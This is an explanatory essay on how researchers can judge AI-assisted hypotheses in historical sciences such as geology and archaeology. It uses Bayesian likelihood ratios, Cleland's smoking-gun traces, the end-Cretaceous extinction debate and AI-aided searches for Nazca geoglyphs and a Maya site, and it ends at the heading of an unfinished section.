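# Validating AI-assisted theories in fields where experiments are impossible

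## Why some sciences cannot experiment, and what AI changes

Geologists, archaeologists, cosmologists and epidemiologists often make claims about things they cannot manipulate, such as an extinction 66 million years ago, the early Universe, or the effect of a poison on people. Many of them work in a *historical science*, which reconstructs particular past events or processes. They infer these from *traces*, which are present effects of past events, such as fossils or the faint microwave radiation that fills the sky.

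Researchers now also use AI systems to theorize. *AI-assisted theorizing* means using an AI system to propose, derive, refine or argue for an explanation, with or without a human directing it. These systems produce explanations faster than people can examine them. Researchers who can't run experiments to sort the good explanations from the bad need another way to decide which to believe.

### What an experiment provides

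Isaac Newton's prism experiment of the 1660s, the model case in Currie and Levy's *Why Experiments Matter*, illustrates what these fields lack. Newton let a thin beam of sunlight through a hole in a window shutter, and a prism spread it into a spectrum on a screen. A hole in the screen let a small part of the spectrum pass through a second prism to a far wall. If sunlight were all of one kind, turning the first prism should not have changed where the light landed on the wall. It did, and Newton concluded that white light is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

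Newton had isolated the beam from most other influences, so little else could explain the shift. He varied one property, the angle of the prism, and compared where the light fell at each setting. Anyone with two prisms could repeat the procedure, which helps separate a real effect from a fluke. Cleland (2001), in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, describes the general pattern. Someone testing whether heat makes copper expand keeps heating copper while varying the other conditions, in case one of them is producing or masking the effect. The experimenter may then remove the heat to see whether the copper expands without it.

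There are four common reasons why researchers cannot do this. First, the event is often already over. Cleland adds that researchers usually cannot even imitate it in a laboratory, because that would take too long and the conditions are too complex to reproduce.

Other objects are too large or too distant to experiment on. Nobody can move a galaxy or set off a supernova, and cosmologists have only one Universe to observe. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, July 2026), a review of AI verification in fundamental physics, compares this with the Large Hadron Collider, which produces 40 million proton collisions a second at energies the physicists choose. Coming surveys will image billions of galaxies, but all in the same Universe, which limits the hypotheses cosmologists can test.

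Some experiments are impossible because they would require too much energy. Physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to merge at energies about a million billion times higher than the Large Hadron Collider can reach. More computing does not help here because, as Grosso and colleagues point out, no model can recover information that no detector recorded.

The remaining obstacle is ethical. Epidemiologists could in principle assign thousands of people to smoke for thirty years and thousands of others to abstain, but they are not allowed to. Wynder and Graham's 1950 study linking smoking with lung cancer had to rely on people who had already chosen whether to smoke. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) cites the study as a classic inference from observational data.

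Some of these obstacles are more permanent than others. No one can rerun a past event, but engineers may build a stronger accelerator, and an ethics committee that would never approve making people smoke may well approve a trial that helps them stop. Cosmologists who study the early Universe face three of the obstacles at once.

Currie and Levy think the inability to experiment matters a great deal. They accept that natural events occasionally resemble experiments, but say these rarely provide enough finely varied repetitions to match a real one. Boyd and Matthiessen, in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, reply that physical manipulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for what people value in experiments. They consider one method better than another if its results reliably discriminate between more hypotheses, and argue that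 detailed observations combined with good background knowledge can sometimes do this as well as any intervention. They also object that how rare the repetitions are depends on the process, since mass extinctions are rare but some evolutionary patterns recur regularly.

Boyd and Matthiessen seem right about the standard, which is also more useful here because researchers can apply it to any body of evidence. But Currie and Levy's worry still applies to events that happened only once.

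### Particular events and general laws

"All copper expands when heated" is a claim about every piece of copper, so an experimenter can test it on any piece. "A meteorite impact killed the dinosaurs" is a claim about one event. If someone could drop an asteroid on a second Earth, the result would show what such impacts tend to do, but it wouldn't settle what happened on this Earth. Cleland argues that this is why historical scientists, unlike experimenters, compare several rival accounts and look for a trace that favours one of them.

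The division is less clear than this suggests. *Hypothesis Testing and Knowledge of the Human Past* (Černín, 2025) contrasts Cleland's view with that of the philosopher Derek Turner, who counts experimental methods and hypothesis testing among the ordinary tools of historical science. Turner argues that historical scientists also rely on regularities between types of event. For example, a geologist who interprets a layer of ash as the remains of an eruption is using general knowledge about what eruptions leave behind, and geologists can check much of that knowledge today.

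Much laboratory work is therefore useful in these fields. Some of it helps scientists detect and analyse faint traces of the past. In Cleland's example, the suggestion that life existed 3.8 billion years ago rests on measurements of carbon isotopes in rock grains about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Other work tests the assumptions behind a historical account. In the Miller–Urey experiment of 1953, electrical discharges in a mixture of methane, hydrogen, ammonia and water produced amino acids, some of the building blocks of life. Cleland says this supported only the narrow claim that such a mixture can yield amino acids, though many took it as support for the idea that life began in a "primordial soup". Scientists later came to doubt that the early atmosphere held much methane or ammonia, which left the chemical result intact but made it much less relevant to how life on Earth began.

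An AI-assisted theory about the past can go wrong in the same way. Its account of what happened may be false even if every general principle it uses is correct and well tested.

### Underdetermination and the weight of evidence

Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

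Correlations raise the same problem. If children who play violent video games are more aggressive, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or neglect at home may cause both. An experimenter could in principle test whether the games cause aggression by deciding at random who plays. Researchers who can only observe need further evidence that the three explanations don't all predict.

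A failed prediction can also leave the choice between theories open, because every test of a hypothesis also relies on other assumptions. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the anomaly.

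A new instrument or a lucky excavation can resolve some underdetermination, but some may be permanent. *Stepping forwards by looking back* (Currie, 2021) describes how debate about the historical sciences has centred on the loss of information over geological time and how far scientists can make up for it. Cosmologists face a different form of underdetermination, in which certain combinations of parameters produce nearly identical observations. According to Grosso and colleagues, machine learning cannot separate such combinations without additional measurements or strong prior assumptions.

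Bayes' rule gives a way to express how far a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. In its odds form it reads:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false.

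Suppose a geologist finds a sheet of sand in a coastal marsh and considers two possible causes, a tsunami and a storm. Storms are more common on that coast, so the geologist starts with odds of 1 to 4 for a tsunami. The sand contains shells of organisms that live only in deep water. If a tsunami would leave such shells 60 per cent of the time and a storm 5 per cent (the numbers are invented), the likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12. The posterior odds are then ¼ × 12 = 3, or 3 to 1 for a tsunami, which is a probability of 75 per cent.

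If both causes had been equally likely to leave the shells, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed, however well the shells fitted the tsunami explanation.

If the geologist had looked for shells and found none, the ratio would have been 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, and the odds would have fallen only from 1:4 to about 1:9.5. Černín describes the same asymmetry in archives. A historian who predicts a baptismal record gains strong support by finding it but learns much less by failing to find it, since the record may have burned or never been written.

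Experimenters can often produce a large likelihood ratio between two hypotheses by arranging conditions under which the two predict different results, but historical scientists have to find existing evidence that provides one.

One weakness of the rule is that its result depends on which hypotheses are included. The geologist's 75 per cent assumes that the sand came from either a tsunami or a storm. Suppose a colleague points out that a stream could have washed it out of an old raised seabed further inland. If this explanation was initially as plausible as the storm, and makes the shells as probable as a tsunami does, the tsunami's probability drops from 75 per cent to about 19 per cent, even though no one has found anything new in the marsh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that investigators can only weigh the hypotheses they have formulated so far, and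 that for questions like the origin of the Universe it may not even be possible to formulate them all. An AI that proposes alternatives quickly could help, but it could also produce more of them than the geologist can assess.

### Four jobs for AI

Surveys of AI in science tend to sort systems by how independently they work. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, describes a range from specialized tools to research assistants to autonomous partners that carry out the whole cycle of discovery. For validation, a system's task matters more than its independence. A fully autonomous program that lists promising places to dig needs less scrutiny than a chatbot that explains why a civilization collapsed.

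One use of AI is to find traces. AI systems can flag unusual regions in maps of the sky or possible ruins in aerial photographs for researchers to check, and a wrong suggestion wastes only a few hours. A program that consistently overlooks one kind of trace is a less visible danger, because the evidence it does find will seem to favour hypotheses that don't predict that kind of trace.

Scientists also use AI to analyse existing data. Grosso and colleagues distinguish between tools that are inefficient and tools that are biased. A program that measures galaxy shapes with some extra noise will weaken the conclusions about dark matter without distorting them, as long as physicists know how large the errors are. A program that has learned the quirks of the simulations used to train it is much worse, because it can pass its tests on simulated data and then fail on real data. Scientists therefore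 need to check the tool, much as they would a telescope, before relying on its measurements.

Reconstruction is different because its output is already a claim about how something was, and the original is gone. An AI may fill in the missing letters of a damaged inscription, or work back from today's galaxies to the state of the early Universe. Researchers can test the first method on inscriptions that survive intact, which shows how often it is right in general but not whether it is right about a particular damaged inscription.

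The last job is proposing or deriving theories, which always need validation. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that AI systems can search and process more information than any human, and describes systems in which several AI agents generate, debate and rank hypotheses. But AI-generated hypotheses are far from reliable. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents observational data from 14 scientific fields, using cases whose mechanisms were known, and found a substantial gap between the mechanisms the agents proposed and the true ones. *When AI Does Science* (2025) describes an audit of three radiation biology hypotheses from the AI scientist Kosmos, two of which failed.

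This need not be alarming if someone tests the proposals. Grosso and colleagues say errors are acceptable in an exploratory tool because it produces suggestions, which physicists must confirm by independent and rigorous analysis before they claim a discovery. That division of labour is workable in a laboratory science. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* raises the prospect of cutting discovery from months to hours, but "in any domain where experiments can be simulated or deployed". Where nobody can deploy an experiment, AI makes it faster to propose hypotheses, but confirming them takes about as long as before. A simulated experiment is no substitute because, as Cleland notes, a computer only works out what follows from the conditions someone put into it.

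### Why mathematics is different

Mathematicians cannot experiment on prime numbers in Newton's sense either, but they are in a much better position to accept work from an AI because they have proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs. The best known is Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that Lean dates from 2013 and spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand.

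A person or an AI writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A core program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof, how persuasive it is or how long it is. In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, people set the direction, AI contributors write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean when it announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

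People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) includes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Reading such a statement takes expertise, but it is far less work than reading a proof that may run to many thousands of lines.

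Grosso and colleagues think this arrangement has been crucial to the recent progress of AI in mathematics. A proof "is either valid or it isn't", so AI agents can try wild ideas and people can still catch the failures. Physicists have no similar test for their analyses, whose correctness is a matter of probability, depends on the field, and often becomes clear only in hindsight. As AI-written analyses grow more complex, verifying one can become as hard as writing it.

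Better software will not remove the difference altogether. Some physicists now use Lean to certify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises of an empirical theory are about the world, and Lean cannot confirm, for example, that a stream did not carry the sand into the marsh. Tests of the AI itself have a similar limit. Researchers can try a method on simulated data, where they know the right answer, but the simulation may not resemble reality. Discoveries would come from situations nobody has observed yet, and researchers cannot fully validate a method on those.

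Instead of a proof checker, these fields rely on practices that scientists developed for judging one another's work. They look for traces that separate rival accounts, compare independent lines of evidence, rule out other causes, and predict evidence that no one has seen. These practices developed when people proposed all the hypotheses, and people were slow. A hypothesis usually had months of thought behind it, and colleagues had time to criticize it. A well-argued paper was some sign, though an imperfect one, that its author knew the material. Colleagues also often had a fair idea of which evidence an author had seen before forming the hypothesis, and so which evidence could still test it. AI makes all of this doubtful because it produces hypotheses quickly, writes fluently, and has already read the published evidence. It is an open question which of the practices still work under these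 conditions.

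## Traces that decide between rival accounts of the past

Carol Cleland, the philosopher who contrasted heating copper with explaining the death of the dinosaurs, argues that historical scientists decide between rival hypotheses by looking for a *smoking gun*. This is a trace that, added to the evidence already known, makes one hypothesis clearly a better explanation than its rivals. Looking for such a trace is probably the easiest of their practices to turn into a requirement for an AI.

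### From puzzling traces to a smoking gun

Cleland's *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002) illustrates the method with continental drift. The method starts with traces that are puzzling together. By 1912 geologists knew that the coasts of Africa and South America have matching shapes, and that the rocks and fossils on the two sides of the Atlantic are alike. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but it is very unlikely that all of them are.

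The next step is to propose a common cause, as Alfred Wegener did when he suggested that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. Such inferences rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which holds that a shared cause best explains an improbable association.

But several causes can usually explain the same puzzle, so scientists also need to consider rival explanations. Wegener's opponents held that the Earth's crust moves only up and down, as the interior cools and contracts. Their theory explained the matches less well, but Wegener could not say what would push a continent sideways.

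Researchers then look for a trace that can decide between the rivals. Oceanographers eventually found bands of rock with alternating magnetism on the Atlantic floor, arranged symmetrically on both sides of the ridge down its middle. If new crust forms at the ridge and spreads in both directions, recording reversals of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, the two sides should mirror each other, which there is no reason to expect if the crust moves only vertically. Cleland regards the bands as the smoking gun for sea-floor spreading, though most geologists waited a few more years for plate tectonics to supply a mechanism.

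The strength of a smoking gun depends on which rival accounts are considered and on the other evidence. Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, describes it as a capstone, since few traces would settle anything alone. A new hypothesis or discovery can also mean that a trace no longer counts as a smoking gun. Cleland gives prediction a minor role, which Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, attributes to too narrow an idea of what a prediction is.

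### Why there should be a trace to find

Cleland's reason for expecting smoking guns to exist comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who noticed that it is much easier to prevent an event than to erase it. You can stop a baseball from breaking a window by not hitting the ball. Once the window has broken, hiding the fact means removing the ball, replacing the pane and finding every splinter of glass. Each takes separate work, because picking up one splinter leaves the others in place.

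Lewis called this the *asymmetry of overdetermination*. The effects of a past event overdetermine it, meaning that many different small sets of them would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to infer that it happened. A few scattered pieces of glass, for example, are enough to infer that a window broke. Inferring future events is much harder. A short circuit may burn down a house, but only if there is something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler, so nobody could infer the fire from the short circuit alone.

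The asymmetry has a basis in physics. Glass shatters easily but never reassembles itself, which physicists usually explain by the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of systems to move from order to disorder. When a stone drops into a pond, ripples spread outwards, and a short stretch of them is enough to work out where the stone went in. To remove all sign of the stone, someone would have to intervene separately all over the pond.

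Cleland concludes that an odd cluster of traces probably has one cause, because one event usually has many effects. This supports Reichenbach's principle. She also concludes that further searching has a fair chance of success, because most events leave far more traces than anyone has yet found. Experimenters, by contrast, work forwards from conditions that are only part of the cause, so they put a lot of effort into controls. Cleland concludes that historical scientists have an evidential advantage over them.

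Overdetermination makes it likely that some traces of an event survive. But Lewis's argument doesn't guarantee that any surviving trace is a smoking gun, which must separate the event from a rival that would have left many of the same traces. For example, pieces of glass on a carpet show that a window broke, but they may not show whether a baseball or a stone broke it if someone has taken the object away.

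Lewis also wrote as if a few traces could make an event certain. Cleland allows that they may make it only highly probable, and suspects that Bayes' theorem could formalize the reasoning, but does not show how. Likelihood ratios are one way to do it, and the extinction of the dinosaurs is a good test case.

### The end-Cretaceous extinction

Before 1980, paleontologists had many explanations for the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, including climate change, volcanoes, disease, a nearby supernova and a meteorite. None had strong support, and many paleontologists suspected they would never know the cause.

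Luis Alvarez and his son Walter examined the thin layer of sediment that marks the end of the Cretaceous to find out how long the layer had taken to form. Unexpectedly, they found about ten parts per billion of iridium in it, against a background of about 0.3. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core when the planet formed, while many meteorites still contain a lot. Other researchers soon found the excess all over the world, and at some sites in North America the level was 1,000 times the background.

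The iridium reduced a long list of explanations for the extinction to two, an asteroid impact and volcanic eruptions, but did not decide between them. The Alvarezes thought it was conclusive evidence of an impact. Volcanologists pointed out that eruptions also bring up material from the mantle, which holds more iridium than the crust. Their candidate was the Deccan Traps, a vast region of lava flows in west-central India that is about the same age as the extinction.

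In 1984 geologists reported a second unusual trace in the same layer, grains of quartz with crossing sets of parallel fractures. Fracturing quartz in this way takes enormous pressure, and geologists knew of it only at meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Some suggested that a very violent eruption might do it too, but fieldwork at volcanoes did not support this. According to Cleland, the iridium and the shocked quartz together convinced most geologists that a huge meteorite had struck.

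Researchers found the crater later. Aircraft measuring small differences in gravity had flown along the northern coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula and detected a circular anomaly at least 170 kilometres across, buried beneath a kilometre of younger rock. The anomaly marks the Chicxulub crater, which is the right age for the proposed impact.

The table gives invented probabilities for each trace on two accounts of where the boundary layer came from. Only the rough sizes matter.

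| Trace | Probability if an impact produced the layer | Probability if the Deccan eruptions did | Likelihood ratio for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaur fossils stop near the layer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Excess iridium worldwide | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Shocked quartz worldwide | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Huge crater of the right age | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 |
| No such crater found | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.8 |
| Huge lava field of the right age | 0.05 | 0.9 | about 1/18 |

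The disappearance of the dinosaurs doesn't help decide between the two hypotheses, because both were proposed to explain it. Iridium helps a little. Shocked quartz helps a great deal because it is hard to produce without an impact, even though the table gives it a lower probability after an impact than iridium.

Failing to find a crater, like failing to find a baptismal record, would be only weak evidence that none ever existed. Most of the Earth's surface is under water, and the ocean floor gradually sinks back into the mantle, so a crater could be hidden or destroyed. Geologists pointed this out while they were still looking for the crater.

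The last row is the best evidence for the volcanic account, and it is stronger than defenders of the impact sometimes admit. Eruptions on that scale are rare, so one would be unlikely to coincide with an unrelated catastrophe. Suppose the two accounts start at even odds and that, given either cause, finding one of these traces doesn't make another more likely. Then the iridium, the quartz and the lava field together give odds of 3 × 100 ÷ 18, or about 17 to 1, for an impact. The crater raises the odds to more than 3,000 to 1.

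These ratios can change even if the rocks stay the same. Later field studies cast doubt on whether volcanoes could spread iridium around the world. If that lowers the 0.2 in the table to 0.02, the ratio for iridium rises from 3 to 30. If someone showed that one in ten giant eruptions produces shocked quartz, the ratio for quartz would fall from 100 to 5. Much of the research on the extinction was therefore about how volcanoes behave.

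Paleontologists were right to stop taking seriously the idea that disease killed the dinosaurs once they knew about the iridium. Cleland raises this as a puzzle, because an epidemic could have killed them shortly before or after an impact, so in Cleland's view the iridium has no bearing on whether one did. But although disease does not rule out an iridium layer, it makes finding one at exactly the level of the extinction a coincidence. If the chance of finding it there is 1 in 10,000 under the disease hypothesis and 0.6 under the impact hypothesis, the iridium favours the impact by 6,000 to 1.

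### Did the impact cause the extinction?

An impact could have happened without killing the dinosaurs. Many paleontologists accepted the meteorite but thought the extinctions were already well under way when it arrived. They could not settle this with their fossils, which did not show whether the deaths occurred within a few years or over 10,000 or even 500,000 years.

Peter Ward looked for an answer in the ammonites, sea creatures with coiled shells that left a much better fossil record than the dinosaurs did. On the Spanish side of the Bay of Biscay, the highest ammonite Ward found lay 10 metres below the boundary, which suggested that they had died out tens of thousands of years too early. A short distance up the coast, in France, Ward found plenty of them within a metre of the boundary. The Spanish ammonites had apparently suffered a local crisis. The French fossils outweighed the gap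 in Spain because an animal can be missing from a cliff for many reasons but can hardly leave fossils after it has gone extinct.

Botanists found a similar break on land. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant right up to the boundary, and fern spores are dominant above it. Ferns quickly colonize devastated ground. The spores are good evidence that the devastation was sudden, but they cannot identify its cause by themselves, because ferns also spread after volcanic eruptions, as they did at Mount St. Helens.

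The main evidence against the Deccan Traps is the speed of the extinction. The eruptions lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, so a sudden worldwide collapse is more probable if the impact caused it, unless an exceptionally violent burst of eruptions coincided with it. In 2010, an international team reviewed twenty years of research and concluded that the impact was still the best explanation. Two years later, another team reported fossils from Seymour Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, which suggested that many marine species had died out about 200,000 years before the impact. They proposed that the eruptions killed the sea life and the meteorite killed the animals on land, but warned that the earlier extinction might have been local. Cleland uses this case as an example of when scientists are willing to give up a single common cause.

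In *A Bayesian inversion for emissions and export productivity across the end-Cretaceous boundary* (2023), Alexander Cox and Brenhin Keller worked backwards from carbon and oxygen isotopes measured in deep-sea cores. Their program searched some 300,000 scenarios for histories of carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide emissions and ocean productivity that would reproduce the measurements in a model of the carbon cycle. The Deccan eruptions could have supplied the gases in the histories that fitted. The program also found a steep fall in the organic matter sinking to the sea floor around the time of the impact, without a comparable burst of gas.

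This method was a sensible way to keep the researchers' preferences out of the search, and it showed that volcanic gas could account for the long-term changes in climate. But it couldn't determine what killed the dinosaurs. Deep-sea cores usually blur together thousands of years, whereas dust and soot from an impact could have killed them within a few years by blocking sunlight. Both sides also agree that the eruptions happened, so finding volcanic gas doesn't favor either account.

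Two later studies found traces that better distinguish between an asteroid impact and the Deccan eruptions in India as the main cause of the extinction. In *Science* in 2024, Fischer-Gödde and colleagues reported that the isotopes of ruthenium, a metal related to iridium, in the boundary layer match those of carbon-rich asteroids from the outer solar system and differ from those of Earth's rocks. That would be very surprising if the metals had come from Deccan lava. In *Science Advances* the same year, O'Connor and colleagues estimated past temperatures from molecules that bacteria had left in fossilized peat in North America. They found a cold spell about 30,000 years before the extinction, which they attribute to a major Deccan eruption, but temperatures had recovered well before the impact. The eruptions may still have weakened some species, but it is now much harder to argue that they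 were the main cause of the extinction.

### When the traces are gone

The extinction of the dinosaurs may be an unusually favourable case, because the event was enormous and left debris all over the planet. Derek Turner argued in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that historical scientists often face a choice between two hypotheses with little prospect of finding a trace that would decide between them, a problem he calls *local underdetermination*. Bodies rot, rocks erode and the sea floor sinks into the mantle, and a scientist who understands these processes may have good reason to think the necessary evidence is gone. Turner, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, thinks so many traces disappear that Lewis's asymmetry loses most of its importance for evidence.

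Cleland replies by distinguishing information that scientists cannot currently get at from information that no longer exists. Nobody could have found the Chicxulub crater by walking over it. Turner gave the colour of dinosaurs as an example of something paleontologists would never know, but in 2010 two teams reconstructed the colours of some small feathered species from preserved grains of pigment. Cleland concludes that nobody can ever rule out finding a smoking gun.

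The dinosaur colours are an embarrassing example for Turner, but they don't refute the general point. Cleland's successes are cases where the evidence turned out to exist, and the cases where it didn't are by nature less famous. Knowing that a decisive trace might turn up someday also gives no help in choosing between two hypotheses now. The sensible policy in the meantime is to leave the choice open, which people find difficult, and which an AI will only do if its users let it. (Traces are also not the only route to the past, since scientists can infer one past event from what they know of another.)

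Sometimes a trace survives but scientists still cannot tell what produced it. In 1984 searchers in Antarctica found a Martian meteorite, now called ALH84001. It contains tiny crystals of magnetite, about a quarter of which are six-sided in cross-section and almost chemically pure. Some bacteria on Earth make crystals just like these, and in the 1990s scientists knew of no nonbiological process that did. A team at the Johnson Space Center called the crystals a "smoking gun" for life on Mars.

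When Cleland described the case in 2002, most scientists were unconvinced. They thought that nobody had done enough to rule out a lifeless process, and despite intense study nobody had found a second trace that was as hard to explain without life. For the meteorite impact, shocked quartz had been that second trace. When scientists say that no known lifeless process makes such crystals, the low probability they give to a lifeless origin may reflect either their knowledge of chemistry or gaps in it. Geologists had a much better reason to give a low probability to a volcanic origin for shocked quartz, because they had looked for it at volcanoes and had not found it.

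### A requirement for AI

Cleland's method suggests a simple requirement: **an AI-assisted hypothesis about the past must name a trace that its rivals forbid or make improbable.**

Suppose an archaeologist asks an AI why people abandoned an ancient town. It answers that there was a drought, and cites as evidence that the town shrank, the granaries emptied, and the newest pottery is all of one date. War or disease would explain these facts about as well, so each likelihood ratio is close to 1. Adding more details to the story of the drought would make the answer worse. A better answer would say that mud from a nearby lake should show a long dry spell beginning before the town started to shrink, which war gives no reason to expect.

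The requirement rules out many plausible accounts before anyone spends money on them. Non-specialists can apply part of it, since they can at least check whether the answer names a trace. But an AI can satisfy it too easily in at least two ways.

A comparison between rival accounts can mislead if the rivals are weak, because almost any trace looks decisive against an absurd alternative. If disease had been the only rival to an asteroid impact as the cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, the iridium evidence would have seemed to settle the question in 1980. Volcanologists who disliked that conclusion showed that it didn't. The rivals should therefore come from the people who hold them, or at least from the published debate, because an AI's theory has barely been tested if it has been compared only with alternatives the AI made up.

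An AI can also defend a theory by naming a trace that nobody is likely to find. Cleland makes a similar complaint about human scientists. The geologist James Powell said the impact theory predicted a crater, then immediately added that the crater might have disappeared. Such caution is reasonable, but a predicted trace should not count in a hypothesis's favor until someone finds it. The AI should say where to look and how likely the trace is to have survived, so that people can tell whether it is proposing a workable search or excusing a lack of evidence.

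Someone also has to check the claim that the trace is improbable under the rival accounts. An AI may be right that volcanoes do not produce shocked quartz, but that claim rests on fieldwork. When nobody has done the equivalent fieldwork for another trace, any figure for its probability under a rival account is a guess.

### Finding traces with AI

AI systems also search for the traces themselves. Researchers then need to check separately whether a trace is real, whether it is new, and whether it discriminates between hypotheses. Press coverage tends to treat evidence that a trace is real or new as if it showed that the trace discriminates between hypotheses.

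The best-known example comes from the Nazca region of Peru, where ancient people made large drawings, called geoglyphs, on the desert floor. Archaeologists had found 430 figurative geoglyphs in nearly a century. Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues then searched the entire region with an image-recognition model, as reported in *AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs* (2024). Their search concentrated on small "relief-type" figures because earlier surveys had already located the large line drawings (Gizmodo, 2024).

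The model only suggested possible geoglyphs, and people had to confirm each one. It spots the outlines of geoglyphs 20 times faster than humans do, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *See Newly Discovered Nazca Drawings That Depict Llamas, Human Sacrifices and More*. National Geographic's *How hundreds of mysterious Nasca lines have been uncovered* reports that archaeologists picked out 1,309 promising sites from the model's suggestions, then examined candidates on the ground and with drones. Six months of fieldwork confirmed 303 new figurative geoglyphs.

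That is about 23 per cent of the 1,309 candidates. Archaeology Magazine's *Nazca Ghost Glyphs* reported in early 2025 that hundreds of the AI's candidates had yet to be investigated, so it would be wrong to call the rest false alarms. The 303, at least, do well on the first check, because people went and looked. Other archaeologists divide the work in a similar way. *Multiscale anthropogenic feature detection in the Argentinian Andes*, published in 2026, combines machine learning on satellite images of roughly 1,750 square kilometres with drone flights and surveys on foot.

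It is less clear whether the Nazca finds distinguish between hypotheses. Sakai and colleagues use them to argue that the two types of geoglyph had different purposes. About 82 per cent of the motifs on relief-type figures are humans or things people had modified, such as domesticated animals, and the figures lie on average 43 metres from winding footpaths. The line drawings mostly show wild animals and lie on average 34 metres from a network of straight lines and trapezoids. The team concludes that individuals or small groups made the relief figures to look at from the paths, while whole communities used the line drawings for rituals.

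The difference in subject matter is hard to attribute to chance. The distances are weaker evidence than they look, because paths criss-cross the whole area and a figure placed at random might also end up near one. A *null model*, which is a simulation or reshuffling of the data in which the claimed effect is absent, would show how often chance produces the same pattern. *Geoglyphs and formative-period activity in the middle Chillón Valley, Peru* (2026) applies this kind of test to geoglyphs elsewhere in the country. It compares their distances from likely routes with those of randomly placed points, and repeats the comparison under different assumptions about where people could have put a geoglyph. These assumptions matter because if steep ground was unsuitable for both paths and drawings, the two will tend to be close together even if nobody wanted to see the drawings from the paths.

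The second example went wrong at a different point. In November 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents belonging to Pietro Miotti, an AI researcher at Google, had used lidar data to find an unknown Maya site in Mexico. Lidar maps the ground by firing laser pulses through gaps in the forest canopy. Miotti explains in *My AI Agents (Re)discovered a Maya Site in 72 Hours* that the agents turned NASA data covering about 1,200 square kilometres into images, and 48 of them searched the images for pyramids, platforms and plazas. One hilltop seemed to have a plaza, a pyramid and a raised courtyard.

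Miotti, who is not an archaeologist, had the agents check whether the site was real. They went back to the raw laser measurements and confirmed that the shapes were in the ground, under 10 to 17 metres of forest, and were not produced by the trees. Someone would still have to visit the site to find out who built the structures and when.

A team led by Francisco Estrada-Belli of Tulane University had already mapped the site and published it in 2025, but the agents' literature search found no mention of it, and Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History replied that it had no registered site at that location. *AI-Pilled Tech Bro Claims His Agents Found an Ancient Maya Site* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the archaeologist Sarah Parcak publicly pointed out the earlier work and added that a site missing from the government's database can still be known and mapped. Miotti corrected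 the post and now says that the agents "rediscovered" the site.

Failing the second check affects who gets credit for finding the pyramid, but it did not weaken the evidence, because the pyramid is there even if Estrada-Belli's team saw it first. The mistake would be more serious if a theory counted the site twice, once from the 2025 paper and once from the agents.

Miotti suggests that the site was a small Maya civic centre from between about AD 250 and 900, but calls this speculation from a long chat with the agents. A hollow next to the pyramid might have been a rainwater reservoir or just a hole. Excavators could probably find out which by checking for a lining and for the kind of mud that settles in standing water. A single hilltop provides very little evidence on larger questions, such as the size of the Maya population. Estrada-Belli's team analysed lidar covering 95,000 square kilometres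 and argued that the population was much larger than previously estimated, possibly more than 16 million at its peak. Researchers can use the number of buildings across a whole region to decide between high and low estimates, provided that people were living in most of them at the same time.

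## When independent lines of evidence agree

A single trace rarely settles a question about the past, because researchers may have misread it. Geologists trusted the iridium and the shocked quartz together more than they trusted either alone, since a single mistake could not easily explain both. AI makes agreement much easier to obtain. Anyone can ask five language models why people abandoned an ancient town and get the same answer five times within a minute. Those answers could be five pieces of evidence or only one, depending on why the models agree.

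### Consilience and independence

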